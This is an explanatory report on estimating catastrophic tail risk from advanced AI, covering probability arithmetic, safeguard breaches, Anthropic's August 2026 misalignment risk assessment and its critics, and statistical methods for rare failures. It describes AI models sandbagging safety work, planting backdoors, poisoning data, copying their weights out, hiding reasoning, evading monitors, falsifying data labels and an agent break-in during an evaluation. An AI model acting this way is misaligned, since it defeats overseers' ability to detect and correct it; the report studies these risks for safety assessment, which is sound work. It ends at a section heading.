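# How Improbable the Worst Outcomes from Advanced AI Are, and How to Reassess Them When Safeguards Fail

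## Typical-case risk, worst-case outcomes and the tail

Developers of the most capable AI systems publish assessments of whether those systems could contribute to a catastrophe, and they usually conclude that one is improbable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Such ratings can change, and Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what people intend, from "very low" to "low".

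Every conclusion about the risk from an AI system depends on assumptions about who uses the system, what it has access to and which safeguards are working. Readers need a few terms and some arithmetic with small probabilities to interpret such a conclusion correctly.

### How developers build, test and guard frontier systems

Frontier AI systems are at least as capable as the most advanced systems of their day. Current ones are general-purpose, so the same system can write software, summarise a contract and plan a trip. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides their development into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm changes the weights whenever the network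 makes mistakes. Post-training refines the resulting model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Finally, the developer joins the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters. No one writes the model's behaviour down as rules at any stage, so an engineer cannot look up what it will do with an unfamiliar request.

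An agent is a model with tools (such as a memory, a web browser and a computer it can run commands on) and software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. This adds risk because a bad step may take effect before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until someone acts on it.

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which systematically test what it can do and how it behaves. They also use red teams, people or programs that search for inputs that make the model misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in real use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment, which complicates testing.

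A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its activity, and isolating it from the internet. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers increasingly combine several safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when any one fails.

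### One assistant, from its usual day to its worst

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an imaginary engineering assistant, a model that reads a project description and suggests an action. Suppose thousands of firms use it. Nearly all its suggestions help, but perhaps one in fifty contains a mistake, such as a wrong bolt size or a misremembered standard, which an engineer either catches or wastes an afternoon on. The assistant's **typical-case risk** is the harm to expect from this ordinary use. A firm deciding whether to buy the assistant would mostly care about this risk, which is also most of what an average test score measures.

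The assistant's **worst-case outcome** is the most severe harm it could plausibly contribute to, whatever the probability. The Alignment Research Center's example is a suggestion that creates a doomsday device. A less exotic example would be a flawed control scheme that several chemical plant operators adopt, leading to a release of poison gas over a city. Calling such an outcome possible is a claim about the model's abilities and surroundings. It doesn't specify how often the outcome would happen, and it may never happen.

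**Tail risk** is the risk from rare but severe outcomes, at the far end of the range of possible outcomes. Since risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, a tiny probability does not necessarily mean a tiny risk. The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* illustrates this with shark attacks and forest fires. A shark cannot usually attack many people at once, so even the deadliest attack adds little to the total, and the size of the next one is roughly predictable. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few enormous fires may account for most of the forest ever lost, and a forecast of the next fire's size can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

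The assistant's everyday mistakes tend to be isolated, and each does limited harm. If it contributed to a disaster, the harm would probably spread or occur in many places at once, particularly if copies of one model with the same defect were at work in thousands of firms. An assessor could therefore learn very little about that risk from data on everyday mistakes, such as getting the wrong bolts.

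Ordinary training does not reliably remove the tail. The Alignment Research Center explains that developers typically train a model to do well on average. A fault that appears in one request out of ten million lowers the average score by only 0.00001 percentage points, even if it is scored as a total failure, which gives training almost no signal to correct it. Red teams can correct the faults they find, but there are far too many possible requests to search thoroughly.

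### Rare per use, common per day

Suppose the assistant does something harmful once in ten million uses, and its customers use it ten million times a day. Call the probability per use p and the number of uses n. A single use passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent of one another, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one harmful act is therefore

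1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in ten million and n at ten million, the chance of at least one harmful act in a day is about 63%. The average is one a day, but some days have none and about a quarter have two or more. Over a week, the chance of at least one rises to 99.9%. Making the assistant a hundred times safer would cut the daily chance to 1%, but the chance of at least one harmful act within a year would still be 97%.

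Ten million uses a day is modest by current standards. ChatGPT alone received over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, which presents findings from *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. At that volume, the same p would produce about 250 harmful acts a day. To keep the daily chance of any harmful act below 1%, p would have to be under one in 250 billion.

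Tests are far smaller than that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. They therefore developed a method for forecasting rare failures from small samples. A thousand-query test of the engineering assistant would find nothing wrong 99.99% of the time.

Data from real use show the same effect of scale, though for problems milder than disasters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe pattern, potential distortion of the user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of them. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. The researchers mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript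 seldom shows what the user did next, so the 76,000 is not a count of people harmed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives an initial estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This rate measures how often difficult situations arise, not how well the model handles them. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it amounts to about 250,000 messages where a poor answer could matter a great deal.

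The formula makes two simplifications. One is that it gives every use the same p, although some requests are far more dangerous than others. Jones and colleagues instead give each query its own probability and write the total risk as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying together each query's chance of causing no harm. They find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

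The formula also assumes that harmful acts are independent, which is harder to defend. A single defect, or a trick for getting round refusals that spreads online, can cause many harmful acts on the same day. If the assistant's harmful acts came in bursts of a hundred, with the same long-run average, the chance of any harmful act on a given day would drop from 63% to about 1%. But a hundred would then happen together, which may well be worse for tail risk.

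### From a harmful act to a catastrophe

The 63% is the chance of a harmful act, and most harmful acts cause little or no damage. An engineer may reject the suggestion, the agent may lack permission to carry it out, the part may fail inspection, or the damage may be small and get repaired. For a catastrophe to happen, the act has to involve something capable of large-scale harm, the model or the person using it needs the skill and access to complete it, monitoring has to miss it, and people have to fail to stop or reverse it in time. If p is the probability of a harmful act per use and q is the probability that such an act meets all these conditions, the probability of a catastrophe per use is p × q, which can be much smaller than p.

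Anthropic's August 2026 assessment relies on this kind of reasoning. According to a reader's summary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company splits the risk into terms for different kinds of misalignment and treats each term as a product of probabilities. Part of its case is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models are not capable enough to do so.

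Another part of the argument is that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitoring could see them, so staff would detect at least one and act on it. By the same formula used for harmful acts, if monitoring has only a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, thirty attempts give a 96% chance of at least one detection. The argument requires the monitoring to be running, and it works well for reversible harm but is weaker where one success is final. Anthropic argues separately about irreversible threats.

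The importance of this last condition is easy to underestimate. Take the assistant that averages one harmful act a day, and suppose that only one harmful act in a million becomes a catastrophe while its safeguards work. The chance of a catastrophe over a year is then about 0.04%. If the filters and monitoring are off and q rises to one in a thousand, the chance over a year becomes about 31%. These figures are illustrative. The model and its rate of harmful acts are the same in both cases, though in practice losing a filter could raise p as well.

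### Ordinary conditions and breaches

**Ordinary conditions** are the users, access, monitoring and safeguards that an assessment assumes to be in place. They may not cover everything that ordinary users do. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Long conversations are not attacks, and many people have them, but an assessment that tested only short ones would leave them outside its ordinary conditions.

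A **breach** is an event in which a safeguard was absent, failed or was bypassed, whether or not harm followed. A **near miss** is a breach that could have led to severe harm but did not. Breaches can go unnoticed. One blogger's reading of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Anyone assessing the system during those months would have counted the classifier as working.

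A **safety margin** is the gap a developer keeps between the risk it has assessed and the risk it would consider unacceptable, to allow for error. If a developer considers a 1% annual chance of catastrophe unacceptable and assesses the actual chance at 0.1%, it has a tenfold margin, provided the 0.1% includes the risk from breaches.

Over any period, either the safeguards hold throughout or there is at least one breach. The total probability of a catastrophe is therefore

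P(catastrophe) = P(safeguards hold) × P(catastrophe if they hold) + P(breach) × P(catastrophe if breached)

Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance, in a given year, of losing its filters and monitoring for a month. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.04% in a year without such a breach and about 3% in a year with one. Years without a breach therefore contribute 95% of 0.04%, or a little under 0.04%, to the overall annual risk, and years with a breach contribute 5% of 3%, or 0.15%. The total is roughly 0.19%, of which about four fifths comes from breaches. An assessor who reported 0.04% would be right about ordinary conditions but would understate the total risk by a factor of about five.

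By the same equation, making the assistant ten times safer under ordinary conditions would lower the total only from 0.18% to 0.15%. Noticing the breach within three days instead of a month would lower it to about 0.05%.

"Improbable under ordinary conditions" describes only the probability of catastrophe if the safeguards hold. It leaves open how likely a breach is and what would follow from one. The overall risk may still be low, because breaches are very unlikely or very short, or because the model could not do severe harm even without safeguards. Each of these reasons needs its own evidence, which tests the developer ran with every safeguard working cannot provide.

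## Writing down what is claimed to be improbable

The claim that "a catastrophe is unlikely" is too vague to test, because two people can agree with it and mean different things. One may be thinking of a few dozen deaths caused by a chatbot released last month, and the other of the end of civilisation caused by any model a company will ever train. An assessor has to specify the outcome, models, conditions and period that the claim covers. The assessor also has to say whether the probability estimate covers the total risk or only what this developer adds to the risk that others already create.

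For the imaginary engineering assistant, a checkable claim might be: "Over the next calendar year, version 3 of the assistant, used by licensed firms with its filters and monitoring running, has less than a 0.1% chance of contributing materially to an incident that kills more than 50 people." One year without such an incident wouldn't prove this, since even a 5% risk would produce an incident-free year nineteen times out of twenty. But people can look for evidence against the claim, such as a firm that runs the assistant without its filters, or a test in which version 3 designs a dangerous valve and the monitoring misses it.

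### Models, conditions and dates

Developers' published claims include some of these details. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025. They described the risk that these models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The full analysis, by Anthropic (2025), centred on Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which its conclusion would extend to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the estimate does not cover them.

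Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar scope. Its section on misalignment covers two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2, as they were on 15 July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used the same date in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risks from the "July 15th models" were low.

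An estimate of risk can change with conditions even when the models stay the same. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* asked experts to rate the severity of each risk twice, once under "Business as Usual" and once under "Pragmatic Mitigations". A single rating would have left each expert to guess which safeguards to assume.

The period is hard to specify because an act and its consequences can be years apart. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August assessment covers only present models but includes ways they could make future models misaligned. A model's actions this year might therefore lead to a catastrophe long after the model is retired.

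### How bad is "catastrophic"?

California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier AI developers, sets a fairly low bar for catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Anthropic's proposed safety bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

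Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used much higher thresholds when they consulted more than 270 experts for *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their top severity level, "catastrophic", reportedly begins at over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is 20,000 times SB 53's threshold for casualties but only 100 times its threshold for damage. A disaster that killed 100,000 people and caused $50 billion in damage would far exceed both of SB 53's thresholds but would not count as catastrophic in the study.

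The choice of threshold changes the probability more when larger events become rarer more quickly. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing an incident with more than 50 deaths. If every tenfold rise in the death toll halves the chance of exceeding it, the chance of more than a million deaths is about 0.05%. If every tenfold rise divides the chance by ten, it is 0.00005%. A developer could honestly report any of these three numbers as "the risk of catastrophe".

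Both definitions of size leave out some harms. SB 53 counts single incidents, so a thousand separate accidents that each killed ten people would not reach its threshold. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates reported AI incidents from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic" on 13 kinds of harm, has the same gap. According to its description, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

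A claim that serious harm is improbable can also rest on a high threshold for what counts as serious, rather than on evidence. Anthropic argues that it could probably limit the harm if a model copied itself to outside computers. In response, thezvi questions how much of that argument depends on counting only very large harms, and doubts that it succeeds even then.

### Absolute and marginal risk

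Absolute risk is the total chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe. Marginal risk is how much the model raises the chance of one, given what every other developer is doing. Anthropic's August assessment addresses both, which thezvi welcomes.

A model's marginal risk can differ completely from the total risk. Suppose five developers each offer a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon, any one of the five would be enough, and the chance of such an attack is 1% a year. If one developer withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another and the chance stays at 1%. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the five together account for the full 1%. A model's marginal risk could even be negative if withdrawing it would send its customers to a less careful rival.

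Marginal risk is the relevant figure for a company asking what it would achieve by withdrawing alone. A government that can restrict all five companies needs to know the absolute risk, and so does anyone who wants to know how much danger they are in.

The argument from substitution is also much weaker for misalignment than for weapons. If a model tampers with its own developer's research, a rival's model would not otherwise have done it. If five developers each run an independent 0.2% risk of this, the total is about 1%, and if one of them stopped, the total would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. A low marginal rating for misalignment therefore needs a different argument, such as that the developer's research makes everyone else's models safer.

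### Eight ways to contribute to a catastrophe

The misalignment section of the August report begins with a threat model, a description of how the harm could come about. In it, a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, which raises the risk of serious harm later. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which this could happen.

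Two of the pathways concern AI safety research. A model could quietly put less than full effort into safety work across many tasks, which is called "diffuse sandbagging", or it could target particular projects and undermine them. In another two, a model would help later models that are also misaligned, through backdoors (hidden weaknesses) in code or poisoned training data. A model could also escape oversight by copying its weights to outside computers and operating there, or by continuing to run inside Anthropic without permission or detection. In the last two, a model might undermine research at a rival AI developer or decisions in a major government.

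Each of the eight is a step that would make a catastrophe, as SB 53 defines it, more likely, but is not itself one. An assessor therefore has to judge both whether the step would happen and how much later harm to attribute to it. The second judgement is probably harder, because nobody has data on how many deaths to expect from a slightly worse safety experiment.

The threat model also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. This keeps the argument manageable, but a low rating in this section does not cover the risk that a well-meaning but careless agent might cause a disaster.

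### From one total to its factors

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. Hidden scheming, for example, counts even when the resulting text looks harmless.

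The risk is then the total catastrophic harm to expect from such computations after safeguards and people have prevented what they can. Anthropic divides this total by origin and by pathway. In simple notation,

R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered)

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and does harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but does harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data.

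Covered risk divides again:

R(covered) = R(known) + R(unknown, pervasive) + R(unknown, context-dependent)

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists in that form and degree. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough that tests could plausibly miss them. The two unknown terms cover only severe misalignment, but this excludes no relevant cases, because "severe" means able to contribute to one of the pathways.

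Each of these three terms is a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × unmitigated fraction

The **unmitigated fraction** is the share of the potential harm that safeguards and response would fail to prevent. It can be very different from the share of attempts they would fail to stop. If monitoring stops nineteen minor acts of sabotage and misses one major one, it has stopped 95% of the attempts but perhaps prevented hardly any of the harm.

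Eight claims supply the ratings. The last column below sets out what would become of each if Claim 1 were false.

| Claim | What Anthropic argues | Its place in the calculation | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Supports most of the others | |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Harm, known | Weaker: the known faults may have a hidden side |
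| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Probability, pervasive | Loses much of its evidence |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Probability and harm, context-dependent | Loses much of its evidence |
| 5 | Mitigation is likely for known and context-dependent misalignment | Unmitigated fraction, both kinds | Largely falls |
| 6 | Mitigation is somewhat likely for unknown pervasive misalignment | Unmitigated fraction, pervasive | Largely falls |
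| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Uncovered risk | Weaker where it relies on detection |
| 8 | Risk from engineered misalignment is low | Engineered risk | Weaker, though the argument from motive stands |

The ratings within a term can be very uneven. Anthropic rates the probability of known misalignment as high because it has observed examples, and relies on low harm and good mitigation to keep that term small. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it relies mostly on a very low probability. It does not estimate in any claim how much harm such misalignment would cause if it existed, and in Claim 6 it is only modestly confident of stopping it.

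### How much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic defines covert capabilities as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate models and limit their harm. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan a harmful act without revealing the plan in its written reasoning, disguise the act as ordinary work, and hold back whenever someone was likely to be watching. Anthropic's evidence that its models lack strong covert capabilities comes largely from tests of these skills, in which the models did poorly.

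Claim 1 matters because much of the remaining evidence is that staff have not observed severe misalignment. They take this as a sign that little exists, which is reasonable only if they would probably have observed any that did. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

Claim 3 shows how one failed assumption could weaken several arguments. It has four supporting arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, an examination of the training process, and the results of the alignment assessment. Anthropic states each of them cautiously, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines them into "very unlikely". This works if the four are reasonably independent. If each cut the odds of pervasive misalignment to a third, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. But the first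 and last both assume that a misaligned model would have been noticed. If that assumption fails, the other two cut the odds by a factor of only 9. The experiments would also count for less, since part of their value is that the misaligned behaviour they produced was easy to see.

Claim 5 depends on Claim 1 even more directly. For reversible harm, it relies on staff catching at least one of a misaligned model's many attempts. A model that could tell what staff were monitoring would make all its attempts elsewhere, and the 96% chance of detection in the earlier example would fall towards zero. Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring.

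Anthropic's testing for covert capabilities is still partly circular, because a model that was good at concealment might recognise an evaluation and hide its skill. thezvi raises this objection but still thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, partly because other evidence offers some reassurance that the models aren't hiding an awareness of being tested. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities or more awareness of evaluations.

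The emphasis on concealment is fairly new. The equivalent section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) opened with prior expectations about the new model, based on earlier models, training incentives and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model.

### One term in numbers

Anthropic mostly describes its factors with words such as "low", so the numbers here are invented to show how one term, unknown context-dependent misalignment, works. Harm here means the chance of one catastrophe under some fixed definition.

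Say there is a 10% probability that the model has misalignment of this kind. If it does, and nobody intervenes, the chance that it leads to a catastrophe is 2%. Safeguards and response prevent 95% of that, which leaves an unmitigated fraction of 5%. The term is

0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Suppose that Claim 1 is false. Clean test results are then weaker evidence of alignment, so the probability of misalignment rises to 20%. A model that can conceal its work is more likely to complete it, so the chance of catastrophe without intervention rises to 5%. Monitoring misses most of what the model does, so the unmitigated fraction rises to 60%. The term becomes 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.6%, which is sixty times larger, although no factor grew more than twelvefold.

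An assessor who is 90% confident in Claim 1 should weight the two results accordingly:

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.6% = 0.069%

Nearly seven eighths of this comes from the 10% chance that Claim 1 is wrong. Averaging each factor first and then multiplying would give about 0.027% (11% × 2.3% × 10.5%), well under half the correct figure. That method assumes the factors vary independently, but here all three get worse together and for the same reason.

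The middle factor depends on how catastrophe is defined. A 2% chance of more than 50 casualties might correspond to a far smaller chance of a million deaths, so an assessor who raised the threshold halfway through the argument could lower the estimate without learning anything about the model.

### What critics make of the method

The most basic complaint about this structure is that it's true by definition. thezvi calls the total, its split and its factors accounting identities, which hold whether the risk is tiny or enormous, just as a shop's revenue equals its average price times its number of sales whether or not the shop is failing. The support for "low" therefore has to come entirely from evidence about the individual factors, and for Claim 4 in particular, thezvi finds little beyond an appeal to experience.

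This warning seems right. A long product of factors looks rigorous, and it tends to come out small because each added factor below one reduces it. That reduction is justified only if each estimate assumes that the earlier factors have already gone badly. Claim 6 is a good test of this condition. thezvi rejects the claim because, if unknown pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic's tests have already missed it, so it's doubtful that monitoring would catch it.

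The categories are also open to dispute. A model whose misalignment is "context-dependent" rather than "pervasive" could still be dangerous if it behaved badly when it was confident that it was no longer in a test, or when it had a great deal to gain. Its good behaviour almost everywhere else would not help in the situations that mattered. Researchers disagree about how much of the danger comes from such models. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani tentatively holds that misalignment would carry more than a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe even if developers only ever built models that behaved reasonably on the vast majority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that systems with consistently bad goals account for most of the risk, and that rare bad behaviour makes such systems more likely to come about. If Subramani is right, the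 context-dependent term deserves the most scrutiny, even though tests reveal the least about it.

A more damaging objection concerns Claim 7. Anthropic has thought carefully about what could go wrong and has an argument for each of its eight pathways, but it may have missed some. thezvi compares the list to test data. Engineers judge a model on examples they did not use to build it, because good results on familiar examples are a poor guide to results on new ones. Anthropic designed its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so their success against those pathways is weak evidence that they would work against one it missed.

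A threat model built around intentional harm is poorly suited to cases like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agents carried out the break-in during an evaluation, and thezvi argues that most of the harm in the wider episode, including damage to OpenAI's training process, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

An assessor can roughly estimate the risk from unlisted routes by checking past incidents against the lists that existed before they happened. If five out of twenty incidents had followed a route that nobody had listed, the assessor might guess that unlisted routes make up a quarter of the total risk, and divide the risk from listed routes by 0.75. This correction would be crude, because minor incidents may not follow the same routes as catastrophes, and a single unlisted route could carry more risk than all the others. But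 it's better than assuming the risk from unlisted routes is low because nobody can think of any.

In the method's defence, an explicit structure lets readers see where evidence is missing, whereas a bare "risk is low" gives critics nothing specific to dispute. Because Anthropic set out its claims separately, thezvi could accept Claims 1 and 3 for now and reject Claims 6 and 7. Having expected stronger arguments, thezvi ended up slightly less confident that the risk is low.

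The identity can also expose an inconsistency, because a sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part. Anthropic suggests that its arguments would probably still support an overall rating of "very low", and that it chose "low" because of greater uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents. But Claim 8 rates engineered risk alone as "low", so, as thezvi points out, the total must be at least "low" even without the incidents.

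Outsiders can know which claim needs evidence and still lack the means to check it. thezvi finds the arguments based on Anthropic's training process and its experiments with misaligned models especially hard to evaluate from outside. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy under which Anthropic publishes these assessments, describes the added transparency as valuable but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

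## Estimating how often a model misbehaves from limited tests

Outsiders can measure the probability that a model produces a harmful output in a single use by running the model many times and counting the harmful outputs. This probability, p in the earlier formula p × q, is one of the few factors in a risk assessment that they can measure directly. The count gives no information about q, the chance that a harmful act becomes a catastrophe.

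Even p is hard to measure when failures are rare, because tests involve far fewer queries than real use. Several methods can estimate rates too low to show up in a test of a few thousand queries, but each relies on an assumption that simple counting does not need.

### Counting failures and the rule of three

Suppose the engineering assistant passes 10,000 independent tests without one harmful suggestion. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound, an assessor asks how high p could be and still give a clean result 5% of the time:

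(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A failure rate at that bound would produce about 3,000 failures in ten million uses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The model did a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. It did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The 95% interval for the ordinary runs is about 10 to 27 in 10,000. For the runs with the explanation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000. The explanation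 therefore almost certainly reduced falsification, but the model might still falsify labels at a rate too low to show up in 20,000 runs.

The bound falls only in inverse proportion to the number of tests, so demonstrating a very low rate takes a very large number of them. The earlier target for ChatGPT's scale was a rate under one in 250 billion. Showing by counting that a model meets it would take 750 billion tests with no misbehavior, as many as the messages ChatGPT received in 300 days.

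### Which inputs the rate refers to

A failure rate depends on its **reference distribution**, the set of inputs, with their frequencies, used to calculate it. Suppose the engineering assistant fails once in ten million ordinary project descriptions but once in a hundred descriptions written by people trying to make it fail. If one request in a thousand is hostile, the overall failure rate is about one in 100,000, and hostile users cause 99% of the failures. An assessor who tested only ordinary descriptions and measured their failure rate correctly would still underestimate the overall rate by a factor of about 100.

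The most direct remedy is to test on inputs that resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the accuracy of their forecasts.

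Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. That is good for forecasts made before release, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Simulation did beat that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

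Deployment simulation still relies on counting failures, so it has the same limit. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center proposed estimating the probability of a catastrophic output without first finding an input that causes one. Instead of running individual inputs, researchers would mathematically track a whole distribution of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. If a harmful output requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is independently active on one input in a hundred, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to estimate by sampling.

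The result in this example depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the 20 features always appeared together, the probability would be one in a hundred. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, an older technique. Later work has made more progress by running the model and using the results more efficiently.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

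A test normally records only whether an answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to that exact query. A model's answers are partly random, so the same query might get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Researchers can estimate the elicitation probability by sending the query many times. They can also calculate the probability of one specific answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

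Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and a few have much larger ones. The task is to forecast the largest probability among far more queries than anyone has tested. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to plan for floods, is suited to this. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the distribution of ordinary values. Jones and colleagues use one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

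They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. If the Gumbel pattern holds, then among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the line implies

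−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants taken from the fitted line.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10^−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10^−4). For queries ten times rarer, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the exponent becomes −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. A deployment of 100,000 queries should therefore include about one that gets a harmful answer at least 1.7% of the time, although the highest probability in the test was probably nearer 0.01%.

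To check the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and, for each one, generated 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions for making it. They made forecasts using between 100 and 1,000 of the queries and compared those forecasts with results from up to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries, so the many ordinary queries determined its shape.

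The extreme-value method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which suggests that a minority of very large misses raised the average. The chance of at least one harmful answer across all the queries is closer to what a developer needs to know. When forecasting that chance from 1,000 test queries, the method was off by an average factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the baseline.

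The baseline underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

An error of a factor of 20 may be acceptable if the forecast is a thousand times below the level that would cause concern, but not if it is only five times below. Jones and colleagues tested the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect it to extend further, but going from 1,000 queries to 2.5 billion messages is a 2.5-million-fold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

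### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

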